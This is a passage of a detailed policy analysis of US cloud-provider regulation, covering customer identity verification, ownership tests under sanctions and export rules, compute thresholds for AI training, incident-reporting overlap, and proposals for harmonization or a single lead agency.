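| November 2026 chip rule | Nothing, because these are ordinary servers in the United States | Nothing |
| Sanctions | Avoid serving listed parties, with no set procedure for a reseller's customers | Stop the service, block any property it holds for the firm, and report to OFAC |
| 2024 verification proposal | Make sure the reseller verifies the shell company and its owners | Act against the reseller if it failed to check, and report the misuse |

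Under sanctions law, the provider may owe a penalty for serving the Russian firm, even though no rule specifies how it should learn about a customer that has dealt only with its reseller.

Verification might not have prevented the attack. The lawyer's passport is genuine, and if he says he runs the company, the reseller could reasonably believe him. But the reseller would have recorded his name, the source of the payments, and the network address and time of each administrative login, which would at least give investigators somewhere to start. So the proposal would probably do more to help trace a careful attacker's intrusion than to stop it.

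Banks still have the same trouble with shell companies after decades of verifying customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how shell companies hampered the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces banks' verification duties. FinCEN responded with a rule requiring companies registered in the United States to report who controls them, starting in January 2024. But in March 2025, Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. If the shell company had been in Delaware instead of Cyprus, a provider would have had no complete federal register to check it against.

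Once a provider learned the truth about a customer, it would report the customer to both OFAC and the "relevant authorities." These reports would overlap, but they should not be hard to reconcile. The 30-day deadline for dropping a reseller could cause more trouble, because investigators sometimes want a suspicious account left open so they can watch it. The paragraph that sets the deadline has no exception for such requests.

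### Different tests of foreign control

A provider that knows who owns a customer may still have to apply several tests to the same facts. The rules also differ in how sure the provider has to be.

| Rule | Ownership or control that matters | How sure the company must be |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Listed parties together own at least half | It can owe a penalty even if it did not know |
| BIS affiliates rule | Parties on certain export-control lists own at least half | It must resolve warning signs or obtain permission |
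| Justice Department data rule | Half-ownership by a listed country or parties tied to it, among other tests | It is liable if it knew or should have known |
| November 2026 chip rule | The customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | It is liable if it knew, or was aware of a high probability |
| 2024 verification proposal | A foreign individual owns at least 25 percent or has substantial control | It needs a reasonable belief |

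A Delaware subsidiary of a Shenzhen company with thousands of small shareholders could count as American under the 2024 proposal but as Chinese-owned under the November rule. A Delaware company whose Beijing-based founder owns 30 percent would have a foreign owner to verify under the proposal, but the November rule would not cover it if it had a US headquarters and no parent company.

The affiliates rule extends export restrictions from listed companies to companies they own. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List*, an exporter that suspects a company has a listed owner but cannot determine the ownership percentages must resolve the question, get a license or find an exception. The rule would apply to cloud providers mainly when they ship equipment or let customers download controlled software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension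 of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, unless the agency extended the suspension.

Some of this variety has good reasons. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) is meant to keep Americans' data away from certain governments, so majority ownership by those governments is a sensible test. Commerce, by contrast, wanted to find the person behind an attack, who might own far less than half of a company. BIS has also kept one test fairly consistent. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the headquarters test for chip exports to November 2023, and the November 2026 rule applies much the same test to remote access.

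But providers still have to combine these tests into one sign-up process. A careful provider would probably ask for the whole ownership chain, record every stake of 25 percent or more, add up smaller stakes held by listed parties, and note where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. That would satisfy all the tests, but many harmless customers would have to disclose more than any single rule requires.

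### Who counts as an IaaS provider?

Providers may not know whether the proposal covers them. Commerce defined IaaS as computing on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". It then said the definition included proxy services, which relay a customer's internet traffic, and domain name resolution, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. But customers of these services normally cannot install anything.

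The law firm WSGR noted in February 2024 that the definition, read literally, leaves out most finished cloud software, but that Commerce's examples could bring in many smaller companies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), or i2Coalition, worried that even blogging platforms and photo storage might count. It also pointed out that Commerce included domain name resolution but excluded registration, although companies often sell the two together.

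Which companies count as resellers is similarly unclear. A company that rents servers and rents them out again is plainly a reseller, but a company that rents servers, builds a photo-editing product on them, and lets users upload files is harder to classify. The coalition asked Commerce to say that the second kind of company does not resell IaaS.

### Reports about customers, identity records and audits

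CISA would receive reports from the victims of attacks. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would also report misuse it discovered through a foreign reseller, following a procedure it had written itself. Commerce asked whether providers should report other warning signs too, to Commerce or another agency. These reports could be useful together, since the utility in the example would know the attacker's network addresses and the reseller would know who paid for them, but someone in government would have to match the two.

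Sometimes one company would have to file both kinds of report. If a customer with a false identity broke the isolation between accounts on a shared machine, the provider would be both a victim and the attacker's supplier. It might have to report the same attack to CISA as an incident and to another agency as customer misuse.

Verification would also create a new target for thieves. Providers would hold names, addresses, payment details and perhaps copies of passports in one place, and would have to encrypt or otherwise protect them. If thieves took the records, the provider could have to report the theft to CISA, file with the SEC if the loss was material, and explain itself to the FTC, as well as send notices under state laws. So the proposal could increase the number of reports under the existing rules without changing those rules. Commerce did ask whether providers should have to securely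 delete the data of customers who turned out to be American, which would reduce the amount of data they hold.

Foreign privacy law may cause a more serious conflict than any American rule. In 2021, commenters asked Commerce to make its plans consistent with the European Union's data-protection regulation. Commerce replied that it had tried to do so, and that the regulation either did not protect the customer information or allowed exceptions. European regulators might disagree, and a provider with European customers could then be unable to comply with both American and European law.

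Audits would be separate as well. A FedRAMP assessor can check that a provider encrypts its passport copies, but not whether its staff can spot a forged passport. Commerce would review the certifications, inspect providers it considered risky, and request audits. It also asked whether to require audits of every provider, conducted either internally or by an outside firm.

### Small providers and resellers

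Small companies would feel these costs most. A new provider would have to file its first certification before serving any foreign customers. A small provider could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, the same maximum as Amazon. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, most of whose members are small or medium-sized, argued that cautious companies would check everyone thoroughly because the proposal did not explain how much checking was enough.

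The coalition also disputed Commerce's count of the companies affected. The upper estimate of 1,837 came largely from a census category for telecommunications resellers. The coalition thought a better fit was the category for hosting and data processing, which had more than 17,000 companies. If each spent the $93,000 a year that Commerce's high estimate implies, the total would be about $1.6 billion a year, but many of those companies may not sell IaaS, and the small ones would spend less.

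A reseller's customer list is often its most valuable asset, and its supplier may also be its competitor. The coalition feared that suppliers would have to demand these lists to comply. This seems avoidable, because Commerce has explained that resellers are responsible for checking their own customers, but the final rule would need to make that responsibility clear.

### What industry told Commerce

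The coalition asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal. Its strongest point was that Commerce had no reliable data on which cloud services hackers used, how much damage they did, or how far identity checks would reduce it. The coalition relied heavily on a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president. The committee had concluded that verification was unlikely to reduce abuse and might annoy allies, and it recommended that the government first develop best practices against abuse.

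The coalition gave that conclusion too much weight. The committee was judging the 2021 order, including its collection of national identification details. Four months after the committee's conclusion, Commerce left national identification numbers out of its proposal. The executives also came from industries that would bear much of the cost. Still, the coalition was right that the evidence was missing.

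The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks took 31 to 210 days and spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Commerce had assumed 20 minutes and $39. The banks' figures are probably too high for an ordinary cloud account, because banks also assess risks and look for money laundering. They may be more accurate for a foreign company with several layers of owners.

Some of the coalition's arguments are common among civil-liberties groups. It warned that people might have to identify themselves to start a blog, and might give up tools that protect their privacy, such as virtual private networks. It said Commerce should not require everyone to "get a license to use the Internet". This objection is much stronger against the broad definition of IaaS than against checks on customers who rent thousands of chips.

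Industry was divided. In 2022 the Motion Picture Association argued for a broad definition that, by the coalition's account, covered domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. Commerce found that commenters on its 2021 notice generally supported verifying customers, though some doubted that it would stop skilled attackers. In 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for similar checks on AI developers.

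A further complaint was that only American providers would bear the burden. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) noted that US allies had announced nothing similar. The November 2026 rule partly avoids this problem because it is tied to the chips. A data center in Malaysia full of American chips has to check its large customers, whether its owner is Malaysian or American.

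### The research case for verification

Egan and Heim want verification for a different reason. They worry that powerful AI models could help people carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, and they see computing power as a practical way to find out who is building such models. Once a chip is exported, the government cannot get it back or control what the buyer does with it, but a cloud provider can measure how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They therefore oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they think would push those customers toward suppliers beyond American oversight.

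Under the proposed scheme, providers would verify only customers who use more than a set amount of computing. Providers would also keep records, look for fraud, and report customers who matched the government's high-risk profiles. A unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme with industry's help.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and others, 2024) describes four roles for cloud providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against those who break them. Several agencies already oversee security, so a law that gave providers all four roles would overlap with existing rules much more than one that required only identity checks.

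Researchers and industry disagree about how much a provider can know about a customer's work. The coalition told Commerce that providers cannot monitor that work and so cannot know when someone is training an AI model. Egan and Heim reply, in effect, that providers don't need to monitor it, because they bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into an estimate of total computing operations. Both positions are reasonable, because a bill shows how much computing a customer bought but not what the resulting model can do. Under the 2024 proposal, reporting depended partly on a model's potential for malicious use, which WSGR thought could lead to reports on nearly every foreign customer training AI. The coalition suggested letting providers rely on a customer's own certification. A provider could combine this with billing data by asking for certification only when a customer's usage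 passed a limit.

Experience in banking suggests that enforcing a rule is harder than writing it. According to Egan and Heim, regulators barely enforced the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. By 2024, FinCEN's budget was $229 million, including funding for 350 staff, while Commerce's proposal allowed for two full-time employees.

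Since 2024, each side has gotten part of what it wanted. Commerce has not finalized the broad proposal, which the coalition opposed. But the November 2026 rule combines a computing limit with ownership checks, similar to what Egan and Heim recommended. The government has also kept adding narrower rules with their own tests of foreign control, so going without a general verification duty has not kept the system simple.

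### Would a high compute threshold spare most customers?

A computing threshold would exempt from verification almost everyone who is not doing large-scale AI work, including bloggers, hospitals and ordinary software companies. The revoked AI order set an interim threshold of 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H200 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, reaching the threshold would take around 70 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for more than nine months.

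The November 2026 rule sets a much lower threshold, based on the combined speed of the chips a customer can use, however briefly. About 760 H200s are enough to meet it, and a customer using exactly that many would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A speed threshold is easier to apply on the day a customer signs up, but it is less useful for finding the largest training runs than a threshold on total operations.

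Either kind would also spare most small providers, which don't have enough chips to serve such a customer. But a developer could divide its work among several providers, or open accounts in the names of several companies. To add up those accounts, a provider has to know that they belong together, which means checking some customers who appear to be below the limit. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information. Doing so would bring in another area of federal law, antitrust, so they also ask the government for guidance on how providers can share information legally. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up computing power among the key issues for companies to raise in comments on the November rule.

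Any limit would also need regular revision as training becomes more efficient. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss some smaller models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or hacking. They also leave aside the computing used to run models after training.

The largest gap in a rule with a high threshold would be the problem that led to the 2021 order. The Russian firm in the example needed only 20 ordinary servers, far below any threshold meant for AI. A high threshold would remove most of the burden the coalition complained about, but also most of the help verification could give investigators looking for hackers. Commerce could write a light rule for ordinary accounts and a stricter one for very large customers, but the light rule would still apply to thousands of small companies.

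## Can harmonization reduce the burden, and why has it been slow?

Harmonization could remove much of cloud providers' repeated paperwork, though they would still have to send several reports after a serious incident. The main tools are common definitions and deadlines, a shared form or portal, mutual acceptance of audits, and a binding review of new rules. Federal bodies have studied the problem repeatedly since 2022, but the rules have changed little.

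### Common definitions and deadlines

In the earlier example of an intrusion at a large provider, the Defense Department's deadline and CISA's planned one fell three hours apart because the time allowed started from different events. If both agencies used the same definition and starting point, the provider would make one decision and work to one deadline, though it would still have to send two reports.

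The Congressional Research Service describes how Congress could impose harmonization on every agency. A statute would define a reportable incident, set one deadline, such as 72 hours, and name one agency to receive the reports. The statute would have to be specific, because a vague instruction to harmonize could lead to years of lawsuits. In its 2024 decision in Loper Bright, the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

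Congress could also require agencies to use the terms of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to managing cyber risk. A common vocabulary would help most with security plans, but the framework doesn't specify how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Regulators may reply that they fitted their definitions to the risks in their sectors, and that a definition set in statute could fail to cover new kinds of attack. Both points have some merit. A common definition would suit CISA and the Defense Department, which want similar technical facts, but not the SEC, because a technically serious intrusion may not matter to shareholders. It also would not suit the bank regulators, whose rule also covers accidental outages.

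### One form, shared between agencies

The government used 13 forms and 10 websites for incident reports, according to the Department of Homeland Security's 2023 inventory, quoted in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026). Only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accepted another agency's form.

A provider would enter the affected systems, dates and attackers' methods once in a shared portal, which would send them to each agency entitled to them. The portal would need only one agreement with each of those 22 agencies, instead of the 231 needed to connect every pair. CISA already runs part of the necessary infrastructure, and Congress could require other agencies to accept reports filed through it.

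A portal would mainly save the provider from retyping the same facts. If the definitions stayed different, its lawyers would still have to work out which agencies were entitled to a report and when. The provider would also have to warn its bank customers directly and publish its SEC filing separately.

Industry groups worry that a central store of incident reports would attract attackers. The Congressional Research Service responds that agencies have long collected sensitive corporate information, and that a company's weaknesses exist whether or not it reports them. The second point is not very reassuring, because attackers who broke into the store could learn about the unfixed weaknesses of thousands of companies at once.

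Companies could also lose some legal protection by using a shared form. CIRCIA limits the use of reports in enforcement cases, but that limit does not apply to a regulator that accepts the CISA filing in place of its own, so some companies might prefer to file twice.

### Accepting one another's audits

Reciprocity would help most with security plans and audits, where GAO found several departments asking contractors for similar evidence. A provider that works for five departments could undergo one audit and give all five the result. FedRAMP already works roughly this way for certified cloud services, but a contract clause can still require separate evidence.

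Reciprocity for audits would not reduce the burden of incident reporting. CIRCIA's exception for substantially similar reports applies the same idea to incident reports, but it depends on agreements between CISA and other agencies. The Congressional Research Service warns that negotiating these agreements one at a time could leave the burden largely unchanged for years. Congress could speed up the process by writing the standard for similarity into law. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, has urged CISA to apply the exception more flexibly.

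### A binding review of new rules

A reviewer with binding power could block an agency rule that departed from the common standard without good reason. For example, it could require the pending rule for civilian contractors to use a single contact point and CISA's definition of an incident. Agencies sometimes make such changes voluntarily, as they did when they changed the contractor rule's deadline to 72 hours.

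This tool prevents future duplication but does not change existing rules unless the reviewer can also reopen them. It also might not cover FedRAMP, whose requirements are not in the Code of Federal Regulations.

### One ownership check for several authorities

The same tools could simplify customer verification, though the debate over harmonization has been about cybersecurity rules. Suppose a Delaware company with a parent in Shenzhen wants to rent chips from an American provider. The provider could compile one ownership record listing every owner in the chain and the size of its stake, the individuals in control, and the ultimate parent's headquarters, with evidence and a date for each entry.

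Treasury's sanctions office, the Commerce Department and the Justice Department could agree to accept this record as proof of the facts, and each would then apply its own ownership test. The Justice Department would gain least, because its data rule is mostly about suppliers and investors.

The agencies would need common definitions of terms such as "owner" and "ultimate parent", but not a common ownership threshold. A 50 percent threshold in every rule would not cover a foreign founder who controls a company with a 30 percent stake. A 25 percent threshold would restrict many customers who pose little risk.

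Liability would be the hardest part to agree on. Because ignorance is no defense under sanctions law, a provider would probably repeat the check unless Treasury promised leniency to companies that relied on a current record in good faith. Treasury might hesitate, because one convincing forgery could then excuse violations of several laws. The provider would also have to keep comparing names with the sanctions lists, which change even when a company's ownership doesn't.

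A shared portal would help little, because the filings about customers that providers must send to Treasury and Commerce rarely concern the same event. The portal could also gather customers' identity records in one government database. The 2024 proposal avoids this by leaving the records with providers.

A reviewer with binding authority could do more. If Commerce revived its 2024 proposal, the reviewer could require the department to use the ownership terms already in the November 2026 chip rule, so providers would not have to design another questionnaire.

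### What the government has tried

Congress created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council in 2022, as part of CIRCIA, to coordinate federal reporting requirements. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security used the council's work to make eight recommendations, including a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and triggers, a model form, and a study of whether to build a single portal. CISA drew on the model definition, but the Coast Guard did not follow CISA.

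Federal law gives ONCD the broadest responsibility for coordinating efforts to streamline cyber rules, but does not let it overrule the agencies that write them. In 2024 ONCD said it was building a pilot reciprocity framework for one part of a critical infrastructure sector and expected to complete it in 2025. GAO reported no result from the pilot in its July 2026 review. ONCD had not answered GAO's questions by then and did not comment on the draft, so it is unclear whether the pilot failed, stalled or never began.

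| Effort | Aim | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' forum, relaunched in February 2022 | Informal cooperation between independent commissions and executive agencies | Inactive since late 2024 |
| Eight recommendations, September 2023 | Common definitions, deadlines and forms for incident reports | No status report from Homeland Security as of May 2026 |
| National Security Memorandum 22, April 2024 | A harmonization plan from Homeland Security by April 2025 | Work paused while the White House reviewed the memorandum; review unfinished in June 2026 |
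| ONCD's reciprocity pilot, announced in 2024 | Test how regulators could accept one another's assessments | No result in GAO's July 2026 review |
| National cyber strategy, March 2026 | Simpler rules and closer alignment between regulators and industry | No implementation plan as of July 2026 |
| CIRCIA final rule | Incident reports to CISA, with an exception for similar reports | Under White House review on November 10, 2026 |

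One of the six "pillars" of the March 2026 strategy covers regulation. GAO thought an implementation plan could clarify what each agency would do. Without one, even ONCD's role was unclear.

CIRCIA has progressed since GAO's review. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross promised that the final rule would harmonize reporting, which fits Congress's original purpose. Former senator Rob Portman, one of CIRCIA's sponsors, has said Congress meant it to be the "primary mechanism" for companies to report cyber incidents, according to *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization*, a 2025 post by the law firm Wiley. But CISA can change only its own requirements, not the SEC's form or the Defense Department's contract clauses.

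### Why agencies have not agreed

Agencies write cyber rules under laws with different purposes. A regulator that adopts another agency's definition risks losing information it needs for its own work, and its officials will take the blame if that happens.

Healey thinks harmonization will keep failing until governments work out what decision each report should inform. That decision should determine how soon the report is due and what it must contain. This is a good way to choose deadlines, but agencies can start before settling every question of purpose. For instance, they could agree now on how a company should list its affected systems, since several agencies already ask for that.

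Agencies also have little incentive to harmonize. Companies pay for duplicate reports, while an agency that changes its form has to retrain staff, rebuild databases and perhaps go through a new rulemaking. Nick Leiserson, a former ONCD official, called harmonization a rare case in which the trade-off is "entirely within the government". If he is right, no one has both the authority and the motivation to make agencies bear these costs.

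ONCD can bring agencies together and recommend a common standard, but it has no authority to stop an agency from issuing a different rule. Independent commissions such as the SEC and FTC have been especially hard to coordinate because Congress designed them to have some independence from the White House. ONCD's leaders told the Senate that legislation would bring the commissions into the process faster than existing administrative mechanisms would.

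Yet agency independence cannot be the main reason harmonization has been slow. The Coast Guard, CISA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) all belong to the Department of Homeland Security, under one secretary who answers to the president. The Coast Guard requires incident reports "without delay", TSA proposed 24 hours, and CIRCIA, which CISA administers, allows 72. The secretary could direct all three agencies to align their rules, although Congress would have to change CIRCIA's 72 hours.

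### Does the president now have enough control?

President Trump has taken more control of the independent commissions since 2025. Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), requires them to send significant rules before publication to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which already reviewed rules from executive departments. The order also requires the chairs to consult regularly with several White House offices and binds commission staff to the president's and Attorney General's interpretations of the law.

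So the White House could now hold back a new SEC disclosure rule until its definitions matched CISA's, at least where the SEC's statutes allow. But the order does not mention ONCD, set a common cyber standard, reopen existing rules or change the agencies' statutory powers. It covers the Federal Reserve only in its supervision and regulation of financial institutions, which would include the bank incident rule but not monetary policy.

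The Supreme Court gave presidents more control over the FTC on June 29, 2026, when it held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to remove the agency's commissioners. The case arose after President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, one of the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, in March 2025. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so its leaders must answer to the president. The court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners.

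The ruling directly covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The SEC is likely one of them, since it also writes and enforces binding rules.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5–4 not to let President Trump remove Governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continued. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that the ruling was interim and the president could try again after giving Cook proper notice and a chance to respond. So the president can press the Federal Reserve to align its bank rules but cannot dismiss a governor merely for refusing.

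Together, the order and the ruling remove one obstacle to harmonization. They don't change the laws that give each agency its purpose, and agencies generally still have to propose rule changes and take comments before adopting them. A commission that the White House can steer toward a common standard can also change course under the next president. DLA Piper warns of less continuity between administrations, and of delays if dismissals leave a commission with too few members to act.

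The rulings matter less for customer verification because the Treasury, Commerce and Justice departments were never independent of the president. Their rules on sanctions, chip exports and sensitive data rest largely on powers Congress gave to the president or to executive departments. A president who wanted the three departments to accept one ownership record could have ordered much of that change before 2025.

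### The bill in Congress

The Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act would give ONCD a formal role in harmonizing rules. The National Cyber Director would lead a committee of agencies to develop baseline cybersecurity requirements for all sectors and additional requirements for particular sectors. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, reintroduced the bill in 2025 after an earlier version failed to pass.

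The committee would advise agencies on their new rules, run a pilot with three to five agencies, and report to Congress every year. The bill also provides for reciprocity when two regulators ask the same company to meet a common requirement. A cloud provider might benefit if agencies that buy its services joined the pilot and agreed to accept one set of security evidence.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the bill has three serious limits. The committee's advice would not be binding, so an agency could consult the committee and still issue a rule that conflicted with the baseline. Agencies and companies could decline to join the pilot, and the process would apply only to new rules. Wiley's lawyers thought the bill was unlikely to bring relief for years. The bill would probably do little for customer verification, because ownership tests in sanctions and export law are not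 cybersecurity requirements.

Making the committee's standards binding would make the bill more effective but harder to pass, because many congressional committees oversee the agencies that would lose some of their freedom. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors or their successors will have to reintroduce it.

The Congressional Research Service also suggests narrower steps. Congress could ask for a joint compliance guide for companies that fall under several Homeland Security rules, which would help them without changing any definition. Or it could wait for CISA and TSA to finish their rules and then judge how well the rules fit together. Waiting would avoid basing legislation on draft rules, but companies would meanwhile spend money complying with rules that Congress might soon change.

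### The information-sharing law that may lapse

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a separate law that could expire on December 11, 2026, protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government or one another. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* explains that the act limits their liability, preserves legal privilege and restricts how regulators can use the information. The act also authorizes companies to monitor and defend networks.

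The act expired on September 30, 2025. After a brief lapse, Congress has renewed it through short extensions. In September, Alger (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* that the House had approved the extension to December 11. On November 3, three dozen business groups were pressing for a ten-year extension, according to Geller (2026) in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

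The House included a ten-year renewal of CISA 2015 in its annual defense bill, which passed 216 to 212. The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* noted that the Senate's draft had no matching provision. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, had vowed to block any renewal that did not bar the agency CISA from countering online disinformation. The agency shares the act's initials but is not directly linked to it.

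If the act lapses, a cloud provider that discovers a new attack will have weaker legal protection for warning other companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* cautions that the government could become less aware of current threats. Mandatory reports under CIRCIA would replace only part of this information, because companies don't have to file them until after serious harm or a ransom payment, while voluntary warnings can arrive before anyone is harmed.

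Renewing the act would not settle how providers may share information about customers. The act protects the sharing of threat information, such as an attacker's network addresses. The amount of computing a lawful customer buys would not normally count as threat information, so two providers that wanted to add up one AI developer's chip use would still need other legal protection.

### Could harmonization lower standards?

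A common rule must satisfy many agencies and companies, which can push it toward the least demanding version. If every incident report were due in 72 hours, civilian agencies would lose the one-hour warning that FedRAMP requires for serious incidents at Class C. The Defense Department would learn of fewer intrusions if it adopted CISA's narrower definition.

The administration's wording adds to this concern. The Congressional Research Service describes the March 2026 strategy as an effort to align CIRCIA with "industry preferences", and warns that the wider push for deregulation could weaken or delay cyber rules beyond what Congress intended. Companies sometimes say "harmonization" when they want fewer requirements. Cutting the number of reports may be sensible, but it needs a separate argument from the one for harmonization.

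Supporters reply that agencies can set a common minimum and let individual sectors add to it, as in the Peters-Lankford bill. They also argue that security staff who spend less time on paperwork can spend more on defense. That is plausible, but a company could cut staff instead, and the evidence about how security staff spend their time comes mainly from companies that want lighter rules.

The reply is most convincing when agencies change only the format. If two agencies accept the same list of affected systems, neither loses any information. The reply is less convincing for deadlines and definitions, where agreement usually means one agency gives up an earlier warning or a broader test.

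Reciprocity carries a different risk, because several agencies would rely on the same audit and none would have a second test to catch a flaw the assessor missed. FedRAMP's second 20x pilot found that assessors were unsure how deeply to test, so agencies would need to agree on that before they gave up their own checks. A shared ownership record carries the same risk, since a false owner who got past one check would get past all of them.

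## Would a single lead agency reduce fragmentation?

A single lead agency could keep the rules on customer verification from fragmenting further. It would do little to reduce fragmentation among cloud providers' other federal duties unless Congress also took powers away from the agencies that now hold them. Its effect would depend heavily on what "lead agency" means, because people use the term for four quite different arrangements.

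### Four meanings of "lead agency"

A sole regulator would write the rules, inspect companies and punish violations, so a cloud provider would deal with one agency on security, incident reports and customer checks. Congress would have to rewrite several laws, because it gave investor disclosure to the SEC, bank services to the banking agencies and FedRAMP to the General Services Administration. If it created the new regulator and left those laws alone, providers would have one more regulator. Some duties would survive almost any reorganization. For example, the Defense Department would still put security terms in its contracts, because it is a customer.

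Congress also keeps assigning related powers separately. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule open for comment until December 7, would carry out a law on American investment in certain foreign technology companies. Investors would have to notify Treasury of some deals and would be barred from others. A cloud provider buying a stake in a Chinese AI developer might therefore have to deal with Treasury even if another agency led on customer verification.

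Under a second arrangement, the lead agency writes the rules and other agencies do the inspecting. Anti-money-laundering rules for banks work roughly this way. Treasury's FinCEN writes most of them, and the regulators that already examine each bank check compliance. A cloud provider would have one set of rules to follow on the subject the lead agency covered, and its duties on other subjects would continue. Finding inspectors would be difficult. Bank examiners see part of what the largest providers do, and FedRAMP's assessors see the services that agencies buy, but a small web host may never have dealt with either. The lead agency would have to hire inspectors or rely on private auditors.

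A third possibility is an agency that only receives reports and passes them on, as the National Response Center already does for oil and chemical spills. The Transportation Security Administration has proposed a similar arrangement for pipelines and railroads. Companies would report cyber incidents to CISA, the Congressional Research Service explains, while TSA would still approve their security programs. As with a shared portal, a provider would send fewer reports but would still have to warn its banks and investors itself. The receiving agency would also have to forward reports quickly, because a half-day delay would defeat most of the purpose of FedRAMP's one-hour deadline.

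The last arrangement is a coordinator that can overrule other agencies. ONCD has the job of coordinating but lacks this power. Companies would rarely deal with such a coordinator and would notice its work gradually, as agencies revised their definitions and forms. Every existing duty would stay in force until the responsible agency changed it, and the coordinator could not change requirements that Congress wrote into law, such as the 30-day deadline for a bank to tell its regulator about a new service contract.

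### The theory for and against merging powers

Supporters of consolidation expect it to make one agency clearly responsible for answering companies' questions and accountable to Congress. They also expect one legal office to interpret a single set of definitions, and the government to pay for one database and one team of inspectors instead of several. The Congressional Research Service adds that when companies report to different agencies under different thresholds, no agency sees the whole threat.

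The political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* is the classic reply to the administrative reformers of his time, who treated overlap as waste. Landau pointed out that engineers add spare parts on purpose, because a system with backups can be more reliable than any of its parts.

Suppose two agencies work independently and each misses one dangerous customer in ten. Both would miss the same customer only one time in a hundred, and a third such agency would cut that to one in a thousand. Each added agency raises costs by roughly the same amount but divides the risk of a miss by ten.

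This only works if the agencies fail independently. Two agencies that rely on the same forged ownership record will make the same mistake, so Landau's argument supports separate judgments about a customer much more than separate paperwork. Redundancy can also block more harmless customers, which the arithmetic above leaves out. If each agency wrongly blocks one harmless customer in a hundred, and either can block a customer alone, nearly two in a hundred will be turned away.

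Congress often gives several agencies related jobs. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that merging these agencies is usually hard and sometimes unwise. Agencies can instead consult one another, sign agreements, write joint rules or work under White House direction. In 2010, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a joint rule for cars. The EPA regulated greenhouse gases and NHTSA regulated fuel economy. Both agencies kept their powers, and carmakers could design one fleet to satisfy both.

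Coordination takes staff time, though, and can leave responsibility as unclear as overlap does. It also depends on continued support from the agencies or someone above them.

### What happened when Congress merged agencies

The largest recent test is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002 by combining all or part of 22 agencies. Travelers entering the country benefited because one agency, Customs and Border Protection, now handles the immigration, customs and agricultural inspections that three departments used to divide.

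The agricultural work seems to have suffered. In a GAO survey published in 2006, most experienced agricultural inspectors said they were doing fewer inspections than before the merger. Inspecting fruit for insects was bound to get less attention in a department built to stop terrorists. A cloud regulator could have the same trouble. If its leaders cared most about Chinese access to AI chips, they might take a long time to address a credit union's worries about outages.

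Agencies within the Department of Homeland Security still operated under separate laws after the merger, so CISA, TSA and the Coast Guard wrote different incident rules. Management was also slow to improve. GAO put the department's transformation on its high-risk list in 2003, and parts of the problem were still on the list in 2025. Congress kept its oversight divided too. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that called the department's leaders to testify.

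This history is evidence against expecting a merger to produce common definitions quickly. It doesn't prove that the merger was a mistake, since nobody can observe what the 22 agencies would have done had they stayed separate.

Federal agencies reduced some of the fragmentation in export controls without merging. In 2010 Robert Gates, then defense secretary, called for a single licensing agency to replace the separate offices at the State, Commerce and Treasury departments. Congress never created it, but over the next several years the departments moved thousands of less sensitive items from State's control list to Commerce's, and State and Commerce aligned some of their definitions. These changes gave exporters part of the benefit of a single agency, though they took sustained pressure from the White House, and some companies still need to deal with all three departments.

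### Who led the November 2026 chip rule?

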